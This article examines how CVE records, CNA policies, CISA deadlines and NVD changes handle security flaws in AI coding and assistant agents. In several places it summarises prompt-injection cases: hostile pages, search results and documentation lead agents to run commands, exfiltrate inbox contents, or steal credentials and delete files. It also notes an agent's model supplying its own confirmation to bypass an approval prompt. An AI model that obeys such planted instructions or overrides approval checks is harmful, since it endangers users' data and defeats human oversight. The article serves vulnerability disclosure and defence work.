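| Claude Code trusted every address on Hugging Face | CVE-2026-54316 | A warning, until the machine has version 2.1.163 or later |
| Claude Code's old trust dialog didn't explain that files could run | GitHub advisory, with no CVE ID listed | A warning on old versions, but only if the scanner also reads GitHub's advisories |
| TrustFall in Claude Code | None known | Nothing |
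| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | Nothing, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers |
| MoviePilot's agent could run an attacker's command | CVE-2026-77931 | A warning on every version |

Only the first warning works as it should, since it names a real flaw and goes away after an update.

### What never gets a record

CNAs don't publish the reports they turn down, so nobody can measure the gap these refusals leave in vulnerability databases. The known cases include TrustFall and OX Security's findings on four coding tools. A company that used all four tools and relied on its vulnerability scanner would not know that anyone had reported a problem.

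Hosted services leave a more predictable gap. OpenAI has been a CNA since November 2025 at the latest, and its policy is generally not to reserve CVE IDs for problems on its own servers. The policy makes some sense because customers have nothing to install. But it would normally exclude an attack like ShadowLeak, in which a hosted agent sent out the contents of a user's inbox, so customers would have no CVE record from which to learn that they should check what had leaked.

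OpenAI could choose otherwise, as Microsoft did when it gave EchoLeak an ID. The backup company Commvault expressly includes its hosted products in its scope, according to PatchControl's (2025) copy of the CVE newsletter. OpenAI's Operator has a record from before the policy, CVE-2025-7021. The flaw let a web page fill the screen with fake browser controls and capture what the user typed, according to CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)*.

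The OpenAI policy also excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection. The second exclusion could cover much of what researchers complain about in agents. Anthropic used similar language about the red warning that Claude Code shows for one risky setting but not for another. If a supplier can call a missing prompt an extra layer, it can add the prompt later without publishing a record. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work, although customers need an update just as much when a supplier finds the flaw itself. GitLab published a record in October for a flaw in its agents that one of its own employees had found.

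In guidance of 25 August, CISA told US federal agencies that the CVE Program "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy from the group disclose.io. CISA considers the exclusions useful because they keep the system manageable. Its two examples are flaws in an organisation's own web applications and exploitable configurations of login systems, and it expects agencies to fix both anyway. CISA doesn't mention AI agents, but an automated workflow that a company has built around one, like OpenAI's for spotting duplicate bug reports, looks much like the first example.

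### Deadlines that depend on an identifier

That guidance explains a directive that CISA issued in June 2026, which sets deadlines for federal agencies to install security updates. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, sets out the four questions that decide each deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used?
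- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Does the attacker get total control, or only partial control?

The sixteen combinations of answers lead to five tiers, and the strictest allows three days. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each CVE, and each agency works out the first for itself. A flaw without a CVE ID has no published answers, so an agency that wants to follow CISA's advice and fix it anyway has to set its own deadline and argue for the staff time.

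Agent flaws that have an ID also rank low on these questions. In CIRCL's copies of recent records, CISA gives the same ratings to flaws in Amazon's Strands tools, GitLab and the documentation service Context7: no known exploitation, not automatable, total control. If the agent runs on a laptop behind a company firewall, the answer about exposure is also no, so three of the four answers favour waiting.

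The exposure question makes sense for a server, which an attacker has to reach, but it fits agents poorly because they fetch the attacker's text themselves. A laptop that accepts no connections from outside can still run an agent that reads a hostile web page. The rating for automation is also debatable, because an attacker who gets one page into the search results may not have to do anything more for each victim. CISA may have good reasons for its answer in these cases, but an agency that applied the formula mechanically would probably leave its coding agents until last.

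### Records that customers can't act on

MoviePilot's record has the opposite problem. Its agent reads web pages, search results and descriptions of downloads, any of which can contain instructions that lead it to run a command on the host machine. The program blocks dangerous commands unless someone confirms them, but the model can supply the confirmation itself, as in the Strands flaw. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, published the record on 15 October.

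A CVE record can list the affected versions and set a default status for all others. In CIRCL's copy of the MoviePilot record, the list covers everything up to version 3.1.5, and the default is also "affected". Read literally, the record marks every future release as vulnerable, including one that fixes the flaw, so a scanner would keep warning until somebody edited the record. Amazon's record for Strands lists versions before 0.8.5 and sets the default to "unaffected", so the warning disappears after an update to 0.8.5 or later.

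The Context7 record has different faults. Context7 gives coding agents up-to-date documentation through an MCP server, and an attacker could plant instructions in a feature for customising what it sends. When a developer's agent asked for ordinary documentation, it could receive instructions to steal her credentials and delete her files. The flaw became public on 5 March 2026, but VulnCheck's record did not appear until 18 August, 166 days later. The record misspells the supplier's name, Upstash, as "Uptash", so a scanner that searches by supplier could easily miss it. Its product entry also has no package address that software could match instead.

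The record also names only Context7. This reasonably avoids giving an ID to every agent that might have followed the planted text, but a company that later switches to another documentation service would not learn from the record that its agent was part of the problem.

OX Security's findings on MCP led to a dozen records for much the same mistake. Someone who reads the record for one product can't tell that eleven others made the same mistake, or that a product without a record might have made it too. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked that CVE information show how vulnerabilities are related when the relationship affects real attacks. For agents, a field linking records with a common cause would be more useful than merging the records.

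Doubtful records also take up time, mostly that of people who aren't paid for it. *Becoming a CVE Naming Authority for your project* (Freire, 2025) describes a growing number of questionable CVE reports produced with AI assistants, and mentions disputes over the open-source projects curl and dnsmasq. Participants at the forum complained of duplicates, and some said there were ten times as many reports as before. According to Epoch AI, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. Security teams have less time for each record than they did a year ago, so a warning they can't resolve does more damage than it used to.

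### What the counts measure

People naturally want to use these databases to find out which agent is safest. The available counts measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 57 for n8n, 22 for Claude Code | OWASP's 2026 report | Security advisories for one project |
| 39 for Anthropic | August 2026 | CVE records for all the company's products |
| 2 for OpenAI | June 2026 | CVE records that one website files under the company's name |
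| 19, later 29 | 15 October and November 2026 | CVE records labelled CWE-1427, for any supplier |

The figure of 39 flaws for Anthropic comes from Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, which collects CVE data by supplier. It reports an average severity of 7.0, published attack code for five flaws, and one flaw listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Anyone responsible for Claude Code should check that listing with CISA, because they would learn more from one confirmed attack than from the total.

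CVELogic counts two CVE IDs for OpenAI, but OpenAI's products have at least three, one for Operator and two for Codex. Even the corrected figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 39. OpenAI generally leaves out its hosted services, while Anthropic has published advisories for many small errors in how Claude Code recognises safe commands. Researchers may also have spent more time on Claude Code. Judging safety by these counts would make OpenAI's agents look thirteen times safer, partly because OpenAI's rules produce fewer records.

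Dividing vulnerability counts by the number of users wouldn't help much, since we would still need to know how hard people had looked for flaws. The jump that Epoch AI found in June came after AI companies started searching software for flaws on a large scale, and software is unlikely to have become several times worse in two months.

The number of CWE-1427 records reflects how often analysts choose that label, and is a poor estimate of how often prompt injection leads to a vulnerability. CIRCL listed 19 such records in mid-October and 29 in November. The list leaves out Microsoft's records for Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, which use the older label for command injection. It includes the Strands flaw, which Amazon fixed by changing who can switch off an approval prompt.

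No vulnerability database was designed to compare products fairly. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend the same amount of time trying the same kinds of attack on each product, and the results would include how often they succeeded and under which permission settings.

### What the NVD no longer adds

The NVD used to correct some of these weaknesses, but NIST no longer tries to analyse every record. Since 15 April, it has prioritised flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 presidential order (The Hacker News, 2026).

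SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST aims to complete records in the first group within one business day. This won't help with most agent flaws, because researchers found them before any known attack. The second group should include products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many government offices use, but perhaps not a small open-source agent that only a few engineers have installed.

The third group is harder to judge. The order's definition covers software that runs with elevated or managed privileges, controls access to data, or operates outside normal trust boundaries with elevated access. A coding agent normally runs with the developer's ordinary rights, so on a narrow reading it doesn't qualify. But it can use every password and key the developer has stored, and it can act on instructions from strangers, which seems to be the kind of risk the definition was meant to cover. NIST's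 list of critical categories dates from 2021 and includes web browsers, so an agent built into a browser is more likely to qualify than one that runs in a terminal.

NIST marks every other record "Not Scheduled", so it won't automatically add severity scores or the product data that scanners use. It also gave that status to its whole backlog of unfinished records from before 1 March 2026, and it no longer reanalyses a record after every change. If VulnCheck corrected the supplier's name in the Context7 record, NIST might not reanalyse the record unless someone who already knew about it asked.

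NIST has since found a less laborious way to fill some of the gap. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), a vendor's briefing, reports that from 17 June the NVD would add CISA's ratings and the CNAs' own lists of affected products, and that the change would affect about 95% of existing records. This is better than an empty field, but it means the NVD repeats what the CNA wrote, so a misspelled name or a careless default status now appears in two databases that seem to confirm each other.

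In August, NIST asked for advice on rebuilding the NVD. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes that NIST's questions include whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough. Agents are a good reason to think they aren't, because whether a flaw matters to a particular company can depend on the permission mode, the connected tools and the model. A product name and version number don't identify any of these.

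### Anthropic numbers its own flaws

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gives the company's scope as the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already CNAs. Companies outside AI also commonly act as CNAs for their own products. For example, the newsletter that PatchControl copied lists 18 new CNAs from one summer, including a maker of circuit-design software and a maker of security systems.

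Before the admission, a researcher whom Anthropic had turned down could ask MITRE for an ID. Anthropic now decides first whether to assign one, so a researcher with a private report has to start by disputing the refusal with Anthropic.

In return, Anthropic has taken on a CNA's duties, including the 72-hour limit for public flaws. It also needs a separate route for researchers who want an ID but won't accept the publication limits in its May 2026 disclosure policy.

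The best argument for letting suppliers do this is that they know which versions are affected and can publish on the day of the fix. GitLab's October record lists three fixed versions and appeared 20 days after GitLab reserved the number. Amazon's record for Strands appeared a day after Amazon reserved its number and names the exact tool and option involved. The two records VulnCheck wrote as an outsider have the faults described above. If one company numbered all of Claude Code's flaws, it might also label similar ones consistently, which hasn't happened so far. But a supplier that is a CNA can still be slow, as GitLab was when it took nearly eleven months over Duo Chat.

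Freire encourages open-source projects to become CNAs because a project then "gains control over the CVE assignment process". That control is a relief to volunteers who receive a stream of invented bugs. It is worrying in the hands of a company that sells an agent and has already told several researchers that users gave their permission, because the company could use the same argument to refuse CVEs for its own product.

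A case from ordinary software shows the risk. In June, Citrix described a flaw in one of its network products as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make the product stop working. *Policy Pulse* reports that the security company watchTowr showed in August that an attacker could run code on the product without logging in, and that attackers had been planting programs on compromised systems. Customers who trusted the original description had given the update a low priority for about eight weeks. Citrix may have made an honest mistake, but a second assessment could have caught the error whether or not it was deliberate. NIST no longer routinely provides one.

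The Root is the remaining check, but someone has to ask it for a decision, and neither OX Security nor Adversa AI reports having done so. TrustFall would make a good test because the flaw is public and Anthropic has already declined it once. A researcher could request an ID, wait for the answer and then ask a Root to decide whether answering yes to a question about a folder counts as permission to start a program. In CIRCL's copies, Amazon, GitLab and VulnCheck are all under MITRE's Root, so a ruling there could influence several CNAs.

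CIRCL displays a grade out of 100 for each CNA's recent records, such as 94 for Amazon, 84 for VulnCheck and 75 for GitLab. A report that a CNA rejects has no record to grade, so a CNA could score 100 and still refuse most of the reports it receives. If each CNA published how many reports it refused and why, customers could see when "the user approved it" had become the usual reason.

### AI companies as finders of other people's flaws

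The scope that Callahan quotes for Anthropic's new role as a CNA covers Anthropic's own products. It doesn't let Anthropic assign a CVE number to a flaw in somebody else's web browser. Much of the discussion of Anthropic's admission overlooks this limit. Callahan presents the role as a way to deal with the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in other people's software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, one expert gives those discoveries as the reason to consider Anthropic as a CNA.

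People worry that Anthropic will find too little when it judges Claude Code, and that it will send maintainers more than they can handle when it reports flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026 show that 5,087 reports to maintainers led to 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. These figures don't measure the safety of Anthropic's agents.

The CVE Program has written rules for a six-month pilot for AI companies that want to assign CVE IDs to flaws in other suppliers' products. A participant needs evidence that others can reproduce, and a person has to check each finding. The participant must not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). If a product's security policy names a different CNA, the participant has to work with that CNA first, unless its terms are too restrictive. Cases where the scope is unclear or disputed go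 to the Root. For any other supplier's product, a participant may assign an ID after 72 hours if nobody else has.

These rules prevent the largest companies from abusing the pilot to assign CVE IDs to each other's agents. Anthropic couldn't assign one to Codex, for example, or OpenAI to Claude Code. A small open-source agent has less protection, because its makers are probably not a CNA and have three days to respond to a company that may sell a competing product. The human checking requirement and the Root both help, but it would be sensible for participants to leave competing agents to somebody else.

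The pilot also holds AI companies to a higher standard for assigning IDs to flaws in other people's products than OpenAI sets for flaws in its own. Under the pilot, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get an ID "regardless of severity level", whereas OpenAI's policy limits IDs to "important" security issues. One of the pilot's suggested questions is whether the underlying problem is that a function should not have been available in the default configuration. That question would be useful for agents as well, and it is close to what Adversa AI asked about project files that approve their own servers.

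### Other places to record these flaws

The smallest change would be to use "disputed" tags more often. A disputed record for TrustFall, for instance, could give both Anthropic's and Adversa's positions. But many customers see only a line in a scan report, where the tag may not appear. Suppliers would also object to a permanent record against a product they consider sound.

The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, also accepts failures of AI models and systems that aren't security flaws, such as biased output. It could therefore record how often a model follows instructions in a stranger's file, and how that rate changed in the next version. CVE has no good place for such results. The AI Vulnerability Database could also include the case of the customer-service agent that reveals a confidential note, whose status is unclear under the CVE rules. But federal deadlines are tied to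 CVE IDs, and suppliers have no obligation to respond to entries in the AI Vulnerability Database.

GCVE, a European project, lets approved organisations publish vulnerability identifiers without a central body to decide contested cases. GCVE (2026) reports that seven more organisations joined between late May and mid-August. The project is also drafting a way for outsiders to propose changes to existing CVE records, which could have corrected Upstash's name within days, and a format for reporting where people have seen a vulnerability. OX Security or Adversa could in principle publish refused findings through GCVE and get an identifier that others can cite. But a company could also assign an identifier to every successful injection, and two organisations could publish conflicting entries for the same flaw with nobody to choose between them.

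Researchers' own lists already fill some of the gaps. Rehberger's index of 29 posts includes flaws he gives no CVE ID for, and the MoviePilot record links to an entry in a vulnerability database run by the security company Lasso. Such lists can describe a whole attack, including what the user saw and approved, whereas a CVE record usually has only a paragraph. But each list depends on one person or company to maintain it, and most of the companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

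Web standards offer a model for handling flaws in a shared design. On 24 August a security group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, published a draft process for reporting flaws in the standards themselves. *Policy Pulse* points out that a specification has no supplier, patch or version in the usual sense. A similar process for MCP would have given OX Security a place to report its complaint about the protocol, separately from the dozen products that used it unsafely, but it would not have identified which products to update.

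Finally, the CVE Program could appoint a CNA that deals only with agents. HiddenLayer's *Underscoring commitment to elevating Security for AI standards* (2023) announced a CNA that specialises in AI, and AISLE, another security company, can now assign CVE IDs to flaws its researchers find in other people's products when no other CNA has more specific coverage. An agent CNA could record the permission mode in every case and apply one published interpretation of what a user has allowed. But large suppliers would still get the first decision on flaws in their own products, so the agent CNA would mostly assign IDs for projects like MoviePilot. It would do more good by advising the Roots on disputes about Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, where the supplier and the researcher have already made up their minds.
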